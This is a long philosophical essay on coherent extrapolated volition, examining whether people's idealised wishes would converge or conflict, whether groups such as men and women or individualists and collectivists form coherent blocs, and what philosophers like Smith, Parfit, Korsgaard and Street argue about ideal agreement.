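# Whether people's extrapolated volitions are compatible, and whether groups such as men and women or individualists and collectivists have coherent volitions of their own

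## What would it mean for people's extrapolated volitions to be compatible?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human being. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the wishes people express rest on mistakes and haste as well as on what they care about. Rather than simply carry out those wishes, the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought harder and had become more like the people they wish to be, and then act on the wishes they would share. A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want under those conditions. The word "coherent" applies to the extrapolated volitions of many people taken together.

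One reason for the proposal is that nobody, including the programmers, should trust their present morals enough to make them permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopaedia-style article that restates the proposal, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. According to the article, CEV is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first attempt at a powerful AI and is suitable for the second attempt at the earliest.

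How much an AI with this goal could do depends on how far billions of people would agree. Their volitions might converge, diverge, or form opposing blocs. Men and women, for instance, might each agree among themselves but oppose the other group. So might individualists, who put a person's independence first, and collectivists, who put the claims of family or community first. Nobody has observed an extrapolated volition, so the evidence is indirect, and it is easy to misread without a clear idea of what would count as agreement.

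### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky's opening example is a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a friend for that box. The friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense of the word, is for box B, so a friend who hands him box A has complied with his request without helping him. This can be explained in several ways: Fred will be disappointed, he will later wish he had chosen otherwise, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and one simple fact would have changed his choice. Here these explanations all lead to the same answer, which is why people say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that they have imagined a slightly different Fred, who knows where the diamond is.

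Yudkowsky then imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asked what this Fred would want a superintelligence's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, including answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and different courses of education would lead him to write different code. But some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

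The 2004 definition has four main clauses. The first covers what people would wish if they "knew more", as with Fred and the boxes. The second, "thought faster", also covers thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would prefer a simple arrangement of three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought. The third covers what people would wish if they "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky would not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

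The last clause, "had grown up farther together", matters most for a question about groups. An AI could apply the other three to each person separately, but this one has people influence each other along the way, since Yudkowsky did not want to know what someone would become after making every decision alone in a padded cell. Men and women, for example, would learn from each other during the extrapolation. Arbital's list of conditions includes complete knowledge, all the arguments, and better self-knowledge and self-control, but no separate condition about growing up together. An AI that followed this shorter list strictly, one person at a time, might find blocs that would have mixed under the 2004 version.

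Yudkowsky also named three quantities, which he called ad hoc, to describe how an extrapolation can go wrong or go so far that its result is hard to use. Spread is uncertainty or randomness about where a volition ends up. For example, a person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction within one person's volition, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain bitterly if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree on hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky put Fred's change of heart about Steve at this distance. At a long distance, the person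 would find the volition incomprehensible.

These quantities can vary independently. Somebody who is unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City has spread on that point. Their wish to be a better person might remove the spread, if a nicer version of them would predictably move to Australia, or add to it, if they are unsure what sort of person to become. For groups, distance matters most, because ten years of study may divide people who agree today or bring together people who disagree. A claim that a group has a shared volition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a distance.

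### What "coherent" claims

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions, where those volitions are free of muddle and spread on the point in question and no strong disagreement counters the agreement. Coherence comes in degrees, and it depends on how strongly people wish for something as well as how many people do.

Yudkowsky did not predict that people's extrapolated volitions would cohere. When asked how his procedure would force them to, he answered that it would not force anything, and that there might turn out to be nothing humanity wants in this sense. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, quotes his later clarification that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. In the standard illustration, from Arbital, people's extrapolated volitions might nearly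 all oppose being turned into paperclips but still differ on the best pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings.

If the AI reported no shared wish to survive, the advice in Arbital would be to suspect a silly method of extrapolation and think again. That is sensible engineering, but it makes the claim that people would agree on *something* hard to test, because a failure to find even minimal agreement would be blamed on the method first. Yudkowsky was stricter in 2004. He would have allowed a few attempts, varying how far to extrapolate and trying one alternative order of steps, and if those failed, he would have accepted that humankind does not want anything coherent.

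People can also fail to cohere for two different reasons. Their wishes may be so spread out that nobody can say where they will settle, or they may have settled wishes that oppose each other. The 2004 definition covers each case separately. Its condition that the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" concerns, in Yudkowsky's explanation, decisions that humanity has not yet made and nobody can predict. Another condition concerns wishes that interfere with one another. An AI would leave options open in both cases, but only opposing wishes involve a conflict between people.

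It is possible to be confident about the views of a population whose members disagree. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would accept some proposition. Such an AI might be unable to predict any one person's answer, and it would still expect about a fifth of people to disagree.

Some writers reject the idea of a better-informed volition. According to *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), CEV gives an idealised and unknowable state precedence over the messy preferences people actually express, as though it were the truer version of their values. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, declines to assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky did not assume this either, so the first objection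 is the stronger one. He denied that a CEV has any moral authority, and felt no obligation to change his opinions to match one, but in his design a person's predictable future horror can still override what that person asks for now. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason not to act on extrapolated volitions, though the objection doesn't settle whether those volitions would agree.

### Alike, compatible, consistent

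Discussions of CEV often fail to distinguish convergence, compatibility and consistency. People's values converge if they become more alike as they are extrapolated. Different people's volitions are compatible if they can be satisfied together, whether or not they are alike. One person's wishes are consistent if they don't contradict each other.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each person's extrapolated volition gave every possible future a score from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Two people would converge if their scores for the same futures grew closer as the extrapolation went on. They would be compatible if some achievable future scored close to 1 for both, however differently they scored the rest. Human psychology does not work by assigning such scores, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but in this picture compatibility clearly depends on what is achievable as well as on what people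 want. For example, if two friends want different pizza toppings, their wishes are incompatible when they can afford only one small pizza and compatible when they can afford two.

Suppose one person wants a comfortable, recognisably human world and another wants the greatest possible total of wellbeing in the universe, whatever form it takes. They might never agree, even after a thousand years of reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different ethics could all reach a very good future, describes a settlement between groups like these in which one gets the Milky Way and the other gets all the other reachable galaxies. Each group then has a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

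Extrapolation can also create conflict, by making people's choices identical. In *An even deeper atheism*, an essay about whether humans are any better "aligned" with each other than with machines, Carlsmith observed that complete egoists are at odds because they are all alike: Bob wants something for Bob, and Sally wants it for Sally. In the example of Fred's boxes, suppose Sally also wants the diamond and correctly guesses that it is in box B, while Fred still guesses A. Their requests do not clash, and a friend could give each of them the box they asked for. Once Fred learns the truth, they both want box B, and there is only one diamond.

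Fred and Sally both want the diamond. Their wishes match when put in the first person ("I want the diamond") but differ as preferences between states of the world, because Fred prefers the world in which he has it and Sally prefers the one in which she does. An AI has to choose between states of the world. Evidence that people everywhere want safety or respect for themselves shows that their first-person wishes match, but their preferences between states of the world may or may not match too. When there is enough for everyone, similar first-person wishes do no harm and even help, because everyone can see what everyone else needs. They don't help when people want to be ahead of their rivals, since not everyone can be ahead.

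Most cases fall between full compatibility and complete conflict. Arbital describes two people who ask for juice when only one kind can be served. A helper should look for a juice that both like. If there isn't one, the helper might flip a coin to decide whose taste comes first, then choose a juice that person likes and the other can tolerate. Their tastes haven't converged, but both are better off than they would be with no juice.

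Whether one person's preferences are consistent is a separate question from whether different people's preferences are compatible. Somebody may prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores can describe these preferences, because onions would have to score higher than themselves. A helper could still offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person takes, point out that the preferences are circular and ask again, or make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. A population of people with circular preferences might have no conflict with each other, and two people with perfectly consistent preferences might still be bitter enemies.

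Current usage blurs this distinction. LessWrong notes that people often say "CEV" when they mean the idealised wishes of one person, which are an extrapolated volition but not a coherent one in the sense of many people agreeing. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, used the term this way to argue that a world shaped by even a dictator's wishes, after enough knowledge and reflection, would probably be full of flourishing people. He granted that people might diverge radically from each other as they reflect. So his claim is close to one about compatibility, that other people could live well in the future Putin would choose, whether or not they would have chosen it. He made clear that this was a guess, and several readers replied that a taste for cruelty could survive any amount of reflection.

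### When a group has a volition of its own

A sub-volition is the coherent extrapolated volition of a group smaller than humanity. A group has one in the sense that matters here only if its members agree with one another after extrapolation, they differ from outsiders, and the difference affects what should be done.

The members of a group can agree after extrapolation without the group having a volition of its own. For example, people born on a Tuesday would almost certainly agree that nobody should kill them for raw materials, but everyone else would agree too, so this shared wish is part of humanity's volition and isn't specific to the group.

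A group can also differ from outsiders without agreeing within itself, and this case is the easiest to mistake for a sub-volition. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of everyone else would want some policy. That is a large gap, but two randomly chosen members of the group would still disagree 48% of the time, compared with 52% for a random member and a random outsider. Knowing whether two people belong to the same group therefore barely helps predict whether they agree. A difference between group averages, however well established, cannot show that a group has a single will.

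Lovers of pineapple pizza pass the first two tests, because they agree with each other and differ from other people. They fail the last because each person can order their own pizza, so nobody needs to make a collective decision about it. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity's CEV would set a few background rules and would not manage the details of individual lives. If he was right, many real differences in taste and custom would fail the last test too. The differences that would still matter are those where one rule has to apply to everybody, such as which beings anyone may create and what anyone may do to them.

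A group that passes all three tests is a source of conflict only if it also opposes what outsiders want. People who care strongly about animals might well agree among themselves after extrapolation, differ from a majority that does not care much, and want something that affects how the whole world works. But few people would seem to gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them whatever else they wanted, so the majority might simply be indifferent to what the minority wants.

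Yudkowsky himself described a case in which only 20% of people would care about kindness and fairness after extrapolation, while the other 80% formed a second coherent bloc of selfish people. The majority might support a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, because they would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to leave the 20% out of the next round of decisions. He considered this a real possibility under CEV as he understood it. He thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but he called that judgement worthless reasoning because it rested on intuition alone.

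The two blocs in his example would presumably both have members in every family and country; they are not men and women, or East and West. If extrapolated humanity does divide, it may do so along a trait that no survey records, so finding that the familiar groups hardly differ would not rule out such a division.

Groups defined by their members' values are harder to assess. Individualists agree today that independence is important, but this is true by definition. Extrapolation might also turn some of them into collectivists. The fair test is to fix the group's membership now, extrapolate those same people's volitions, and see whether they still agree with each other, and about more than the value that defined the group. Grouping people by sex is simpler in this respect because it doesn't depend on their opinions.

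### Present values as a proxy

Every study of real people measures their current values, or their values after a little learning or discussion. These are only a proxy for extrapolated volitions, but they can still be of some use. Yudkowsky allowed that very rough modelling of present-day individuals might be enough to predict some aspects of what humanity would want. The proxy is presumably best when extrapolated volitions are so close to current values that people would accept the result as soon as someone explained it, and it gets worse as the two grow further apart.

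Carlsmith called it a strong, convenient and so far undefended hypothesis that human values would converge on reflection. Forethought compares reflection to two people walking from the same spot. After ten metres they are bound to be near each other, whichever directions they took, but that is little reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. The comparison only works if reflection is at least partly a random walk. If something draws all the walkers towards one place, they get closer the longer they walk, and whether anything does so is the question in dispute. But the comparison does show that agreement today, among people who have hardly begun to reflect, is weak evidence of agreement later. The same goes for the differences that surveys find between groups. Two crowds that start five metres apart may still be five metres apart on average after a hundred miles, but if the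 people in each crowd scatter by miles along the way, nobody could tell from a person's final position which crowd they started in.

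## Why might people agree more if they knew more and thought longer?

The simplest reason to expect extrapolated volitions to agree more than present wishes do is that people who want different things often believe different things, and some would give up their demands if they learned they were mistaken. Yudkowsky gave this reason, along with several others, when readers asked how his procedure would get volitions to cohere.

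### Four removable kinds of disagreement

He named four sources of disagreement that extrapolation might remove. People may disagree about simple facts. They may have reasoned badly. They may be acting on impulses that would matter less if they were the people they wish they were. Or they may have wishes they would not want counted as part of their volition.

Arbital gives two examples of how people might change their minds. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone else campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes they do it out of goodness, until a printout of their emotions shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. The campaigner learns a fact about themselves, which changes their mind only because they don't want to be bitter, so in practice the four sources overlap.

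People disagree about the death penalty partly because they disagree about facts. Supporters often argue that executions deter murder, and opponents often deny it. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies did not show whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it or has no effect. A superintelligence could presumably find out, and also work out how many people on death row are innocent. If executions turned out not to save lives, anyone who supports them only for that reason would change sides. People who object only because an innocent person might be killed would drop their objection if guilt could be certain.

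Better reasoning would remove a bit more disagreement. One supporter of the death penalty notices that murders fell after his state resumed executions, but never checks whether they fell just as fast in states that had no executions. An opponent argues that a state can't consistently punish killing by killing, yet has no objection to locking up kidnappers. Both might keep their conclusions, but they would need better arguments.

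Impulses are the third source. A juror might be more willing to impose a death sentence when the victim was of the juror's own race, and be ashamed to discover this. The impulse would have little influence on the person that juror wishes to be.

The fourth source is easy to confuse with the third. Suppose a woman's brother was murdered and she wants the killer to die. She doesn't want to lose this desire, which feels to her like loyalty, but she thinks the law should not depend on what bereaved relatives want, and she would expect to be kept off the jury. Yudkowsky's procedure would determine whether she wants the desire included before determining her volition. She would not want it included, so it would not count.

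Some disagreement would remain. Kant held that a society about to dissolve itself and scatter across the world should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. Evidence about deterrence is irrelevant to this view, because there would be no society left to protect. The view doesn't obviously rest on hatred or a mistake in reasoning. Facts are just as unlikely to change the mind of someone who believes that a state must never kill a helpless prisoner, however certain the guilt. A superintelligence might make the dispute less urgent by preventing most murders, but the two sides would still disagree about the murderers already in prison.

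Nobody knows how many people would be left on each side. Some who now talk about deterrence may believe that murderers deserve to die, and use deterrence because it sounds more respectable. New facts would change their argument but not their position. Facts can also split people who agree today. Someone who supports the death penalty because they think it deters murder votes the same way as someone who thinks murderers deserve it, but evidence that it doesn't deter could divide them. The four sources show that current disagreement is a poor guide to how much would remain, but they don't show that little would.

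### Does love add up while hatred cancels?

Yudkowsky also argued that mutual hatreds would cancel out when many people's wishes are combined. He gave the examples of Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes would reinforce each other, like the photons in a laser.

One group's wish to be safe counters another group's wish to hurt it. Two wishes to hurt different people do not cancel out, because an AI could grant both by hurting everybody.

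In an imaginary village of 100 people, 45 belong to group A, 45 belong to group B, and 10 wish everyone well. Every A wants the Bs to suffer and the As to be safe, and every B wants the reverse. If each wish counts equally, 45 people favour hurting the Bs and 55 oppose it, and the numbers are the same for hurting the As. The 10 people who wish everyone well are therefore enough to protect both groups, even though each of the other 90 villagers hates one of them.

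If there are instead 85 As, 5 Bs and the same 10 well-wishers, 85 people favour hurting the Bs and only 15 oppose it. Yudkowsky's argument works best for cases like his own examples, in which large groups hate each other. A despised minority has too few members to cancel the majority's hatred, whether or not it hates the majority back.

The minority would be safer if most of the majority did not want to hurt it. If 60 of the 85 As came to wish the Bs well, 25 people would want to hurt them and 75 would not. But if the 25 cared four times as much as everyone else, they would outweigh the 75. So the argument needs goodwill to be both widespread and reasonably strong, though most people are not like Gandhi and King.

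Yudkowsky's rules protected minorities more than this simple count does. He wrote that a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one in 60%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen. The five Bs would presumably feel very strongly about not being hurt. In the same paper, however, he reconsidered and decided that these rules belonged to the kind of world an AI might create, and might not be part of the procedure it started from. Without them, a small minority's safety would depend mainly on whether the majority's hatred survived extrapolation.

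He had some grounds for hoping it wouldn't. Hatred often rests on false beliefs about its targets, and many people who hate would prefer not to. He had people grow up together in the extrapolation partly to capture "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", meaning the ideas and company that make people kinder. Whether company makes people kinder is partly an empirical question, and experiments on deliberation provide some evidence.

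Goodwill also produces agreement only where people have similar ideas of what is good for others. A missionary who wants everyone to be saved and a libertarian who wants everyone to be left alone may both love all of humanity, but they would still want an AI to do different things. Their wishes do reinforce each other on food, safety and freedom from pain, which may be enough for the limited help Yudkowsky had in mind.

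### The argument from a shared human nature

If human minds had very different designs, there would be no particular reason to expect more knowledge and thought to bring agreement. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gives a biological reason to think the design is the same. Human brains contain complex adaptations, which are traits that many genes build together, and evolution has to assemble these one gene at a time. Suppose gene B is useful only to someone who also has gene A. Natural selection will hardly favour B until nearly everybody has A, because before then B would often be useless. So by the time a complex mental adaptation exists, most of its parts are already common to the whole species.

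Sexual reproduction keeps complex mental machinery nearly universal within a species because it reshuffles genes in every generation. An organism that copied itself could pass on a complete set of interdependent genes, so separate family lines could evolve different machinery. But if a sexually reproducing species had a mental faculty that needed ten genes, each carried by half the population and inherited independently, only about one individual in a thousand would have all ten, and that individual's offspring would probably lack some of them. Such a faculty could not last unless the genes became nearly universal. Sex differences are a partial exception, since a genetic switch can make the same genome develop in two ways.

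Yudkowsky (2006) had earlier applied the rule to emotions. He wrote that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. The claim about faces now looks too strong. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, concluded that the way people express an emotion varies considerably across cultures, situations and individuals. The biological argument doesn't depend on the claim about faces, because people could share the machinery of anger without all scowling when angry.

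The argument bears on whether groups have volitions of their own, because it makes it very unlikely that any nation or ethnic group has a complex moral emotion that the rest of humanity lacks. People almost everywhere therefore have the emotions that moral arguments appeal to, such as pity, shame and a sense of fairness.

But it leaves many questions open, including how strongly people feel each emotion. Two people may both feel pity for a thief and anger on behalf of the victim. If one feels more pity and the other more anger, they will want different sentences, and it is hard to see what fact would settle which balance is correct. A few people seem to feel almost no pity. Genes that only strengthen or weaken a shared emotion don't need a complex set of other genes to work, so selection can change them quickly.

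Kaj Sotala used this point in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a reply to the prevailing view on LessWrong. He drew on *The 10,000 Year Explosion* by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accepted that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, but argued that minor ones can spread fast and have powerful effects. The standard example is adults' ability to digest milk. The book's more specific claims about psychological differences between populations are much disputed, but the objection to Yudkowsky depends only on the weaker claim that individuals differ in the strength of their emotions, which is hardly in doubt.

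Selection can even maintain differences. A reader commenting on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* suggested that psychopaths might prosper while they are rare, because few people know how to deal with them, and do worse as they become common and others learn to recognise them. That would keep a small number of them in the population indefinitely. This is speculative, but it shows how a minority with unusual values could persist in a species whose members share almost all their psychological machinery.

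Culture also makes people differ, even when they share the same inborn capacities. Nearly all children are born able to learn a language, but they grow up speaking languages that other people can't understand. Loyalty may work similarly. Two soldiers with the same capacity for loyalty can be prepared to kill each other because they grew up on different sides of a border. Much of what they believe about the enemy may be false, and learning the truth might reconcile them. But each might still care more about his own country, since that preference need not rest on a mistake.

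Arbital concedes that it is unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions. In a hesitant, second-hand report, one of Habryka's readers said that Yudkowsky now seems to reject psychological unity, and apparently expects that some people would, on reflection, prefer nothing to exist, because they hate suffering so much more than they like flourishing.

### Smith's and Parfit's ideal agreement

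Some philosophers have argued for convergence without relying on biology. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith proposed that what someone has reason to do is what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making one's desires fit together, for example by adopting a general desire that explains several particular ones and dropping those that don't fit. Smith claimed that all fully rational people would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

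The claim allows for more variety than it seems to, because a person's tastes can be part of the circumstances. Suppose one friend likes wine and another likes beer. They can agree that anyone who likes wine has a reason to go to the wine bar and that anyone who likes beer has a reason to go elsewhere. They then agree about what each of them should do, even though they go to different places.

Smith expected convergence for two main reasons. First, people argue about what there is reason to do as if they were discussing a single subject, which would make little sense if each were only describing what an ideal version of themselves would want. Second, moral argument has produced agreement on questions that once seemed impossible to settle, such as slavery. Where disagreement is entrenched, he suspected that some people had deferred to an authority, often a religious one, instead of thinking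 freely.

David Sobel replied to Smith in a 1999 article, *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?*, arguing that Smith had not given adequate grounds for the claim. The requirement that desires fit together shows the difficulty most clearly. A selfish man with a few generous impulses could make his desires more coherent by becoming generous or by suppressing those impulses and becoming thoroughly selfish, and coherence does not favour either change. Fuller knowledge may not make him generous either, because he could know exactly how his victims feel and still not care.

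Smith's appeal to the way people argue shows at most that they assume moral views would converge. They could be wrong, and Smith accepted that if they were, there would be no moral facts of the kind his theory describes. The history of slavery is better evidence, since argument changed many minds. But laws and wars also helped to end slavery, and one success does not show that every moral dispute would end in agreement.

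Derek Parfit hoped for agreement between moral theories as well as between people. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three traditions that philosophers usually treat as rivals would support the same principles. Kantians look for principles that everyone could will to be universal laws, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles that would make things go best if everyone followed them. Parfit compared the defenders of these traditions to climbers going up one mountain from different sides.

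He also thought that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He took seriously the possibility that he was wrong, because deep disagreement under these conditions would make it hard to believe that anyone could recognise moral truths.

Susan Wolf, in *Hiking the Range*, a commentary Parfit printed in the book, doubted that the moral traditions were all climbing a single mountain. She thought they respond to different things that matter, such as people's autonomy and their welfare, which sometimes really conflict, and that a combined theory loses part of what made each one attractive. She also didn't think it would be a disaster for morality to have no single supreme principle. The agreement Parfit describes also depends on which versions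 of the theories he counts as best. It leaves out act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results and make up a large part of the consequentialist tradition.

Wolf's criticism doesn't refute the claim about ideal judges, but that claim depends on what counts as a distorting influence. If a judge's refusal to agree counts as a sign of distortion, convergence is guaranteed and therefore trivial. The claim has content only if we can identify distortions beforehand, as we can with the juror's racial bias, which is a flaw whichever verdict it leads to.

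People who agree about morality can also want different things. Parfit's ideal judges would agree about what matters, but a person can believe that strangers matter as much as his own children and still want more for his children. Smith's theory avoids this problem by definition, because it derives reasons from what rational people would want, but it therefore depends on their desires converging, which Sobel questioned.

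### A dictator with time to reflect

Habryka's post is a useful test of this because it concerns someone whose present conduct gives little reason for optimism. He expected most animals and AI systems to end up with quite different values if they grew wiser. But he argued that the traits people call evil do not make a human so bad at reflection that extrapolating that person's values would turn out worse than extrapolating those of a random non-human mammal, or of a current language model left to itself.

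*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues in part that a ruler who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals to stay in power, whatever he would prefer. With a superintelligence on his side, he would no longer have to. This adds to Yudkowsky's four sources, because some of the ruler's cruelty would lose its purpose even if he were neither mistaken nor ashamed. Habryka also argued that reaching the top selects mostly for competence, and that people exaggerate the wickedness of foreign leaders. Putin has friends, presumably loves some people, and shares most of humanity's sense of beauty.

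Thane Ruthenis replied that this underrated the pleasure of domination. He argued that many people enjoy power over others for its own sake, or enjoy having a group they are allowed to treat cruelly, and that a world built to suit them would make victims suffer on purpose. He thought Putin controlling such an AI would be worse than human extinction. Habryka, who like Ruthenis offered no measurements, put the chance that Putin takes active pleasure in others' suffering at about 3%, and believed that propaganda makes such pleasure look far more common than it is.

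They also disagreed about whether more knowledge would change what people want. A religious zealot may want sinners to burn in hell because he believes that God wills it. Habryka expected very few people to keep such a belief if they knew everything. Ruthenis replied that the zealot may by now want sinners to burn for its own sake, as part of his picture of a just world, and could go on wanting it after he stopped believing in God.

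Hatred of particular people raises a similar problem. Habryka granted that a dictator might have his existing enemies tortured forever, but thought it would take very peculiar beliefs to create trillions of copies of them to torture. Another reader described a hatred that no amount of pain would satisfy. Someone with such a hatred might foresee that reflection would soften him, and so arrange to reflect only in ways that preserved it. That choice might carry some weight under Yudkowsky's definition, since he wanted volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".

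Some critics worried more about indifference than sadism. A ruler who doesn't care about some group, or about animals, has made no error that information would correct. Habryka answered that such a ruler would have no reason to create beings he didn't care about. He also argued that efficient technology would rarely involve suffering, giving the example of meat, which would ideally come from a mass of growing cells rather than a cow that can feel pain. His critic replied that someone who likes unspoiled nature and is indifferent to wild animals would still fill the world with animals that suffer.

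Zach Stein-Perlman questioned whether Putin would reflect at all, since people dislike changing their minds and he might ignore an AI that told him he was wrong. Habryka thought that a capable man with centuries ahead of him would at least want to become more intelligent. Someone else replied that he could do that without re-examining his values. This is a strong objection to giving Putin power, but it is less relevant to his extrapolated volition, which assumes he reflects. Another critic complained that nobody has specified the extrapolation precisely enough to predict its effect on anyone, which is equally a reason to doubt confident pessimism.

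A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a response from May 2026, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and that the figure might be nearer 10% among those who win great power. If those guesses are right, the difference matters, because humanity's combined volition would include the cruel roughly in proportion to their numbers, along with the many people who would oppose them, while a single ruler's volition would not be balanced by anyone else's. Habryka's optimism could therefore be right about most people even if it is wrong about dictators.

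Another commenter gave the example of beer, where two people can differ without either being cruel or mistaken. Most people dislike beer at first, and many who keep drinking it come to enjoy it. Someone who acquired the taste and someone who never did could both know everything about beer and each be content with their own preference. The commenter suspected that caring about other people might be an acquired taste as well.

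## Why might better-informed people still disagree?

Someone who has learned to like beer and someone who never did can disagree without either being wrong. Some philosophers think the same could be true of two people who disagree about torture.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

In a 1999 article, *Morality as Consistency in Living*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula acts deliberately, knows exactly what his victims feel, and reasons without error. None of his other wishes conflicts with his cruelty, and he does not wish he were kinder. Sharon Street discussed such characters in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) and accepted that a man like this would have good reason to go on torturing people.

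Caligula and an equally coherent kind person would never agree if two premises are true. The first is that information and good reasoning can change someone's basic wishes only by exposing a false belief behind them or a conflict between them. The second is that a person's wishes can be thoroughly cruel without involving either. Caligula could then reflect forever and stay cruel, while the kind person did the same and stayed kind.

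Anyone who thinks all ideal reasoners must converge has to deny one of these premises. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), in effect denied that a coherent Caligula is possible. She argued, roughly, that people can treat something as a reason to act only because they value themselves as beings who act for reasons, and that consistency then commits them to valuing everyone else in the same way. On this view, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he treats his own projects as important and his victim's as worthless.

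The hard step is from oneself to everyone else. Korsgaard argued for it by saying that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private, so a victim's cry gives the torturer a reason to stop. But Caligula could fully understand why his victim wants the torture to end without himself wanting it to end, and it is hard to find a contradiction in that.

Parfit believed that some things matter whatever anyone wants. On his view, a fully informed Caligula would learn that suffering matters. But people can agree about what matters without changing what they want, so Caligula might admit that torture is wrong and keep torturing people.

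Korsgaard and Street are both constructivists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that any truths about what people ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. Korsgaard follows Kant and expects some moral judgements to hold from every possible point of view, while Street follows Hume and doesn't. Street thinks her conclusion that Caligula could have reason to torture people sounds worse than it is, because people picture an otherwise ordinary man who enjoys torture. She argues that a being with no affection, shame or need for company to restrain his cruelty would be very unlike any human, and that everyone else would still have excellent reason to lock him up.

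That suggests a better reply for someone who expects *human* volitions to converge. They can accept that a coherent Caligula is possible but deny that any real person is like him. Even the historical Caligula, according to ancient writers, was devoted to his sister Drusilla and grieved extravagantly when she died. Real people have many conflicting wishes, and reflection can lead them to revise some. But this reply makes convergence depend on human psychology rather than on reason alone. It also creates another difficulty, because a person can resolve conflicting wishes in more than one way.

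### One person, several endpoints

In an essay on idealised values, Joe Carlsmith contrasted humans with an imaginary robot called Clippy. Clippy's programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in one particular place in its code, so anyone who made Clippy more intelligent could check that it still had the same goal. Human wishes, habits and beliefs are tangled together, with no single place that specifies a goal, and an extrapolation has to make them more orderly. It cannot simply preserve a person's true values as it does so, because on this view those values are whatever the extrapolation produces.

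Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors in logic turns most of its readers into egoists. A woman who considers herself an altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her extrapolated self is to have full information, presumably it must read the book. She would call her conversion brainwashing before reading the book and an insight afterward.

The order of her reading may also matter. She might find the case for altruism sentimental if she read the novel first, but find the novel shallow if she read it last, after decades of looking after other people. Either way, she would have read everything. Carlsmith observed that people often acquire values haphazardly. For example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and begins to spend time with libertarians. Yudkowsky similarly conceded that versions of Fred, his hunter-gatherer,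 would probably write different AIs even if only quantum chance had made them diverge.

Philosophers had already found this difficulty in theories that define a person's good as what a fully informed version of them would want. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel pointed out that choosing between lives requires knowing what each is like to live. A person who tried the lives one after another would carry memories from each into the next. Someone who arrives with vivid memories of New York cannot learn what it is like to be Amish and never to have known any other life.

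The person could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But they would then have to compare thousands of partly incompatible lives at once, and they might not reach one settled opinion. Sobel also worried that such an experienced adviser might look down on the original person's life and even want that person dead, much as some people would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

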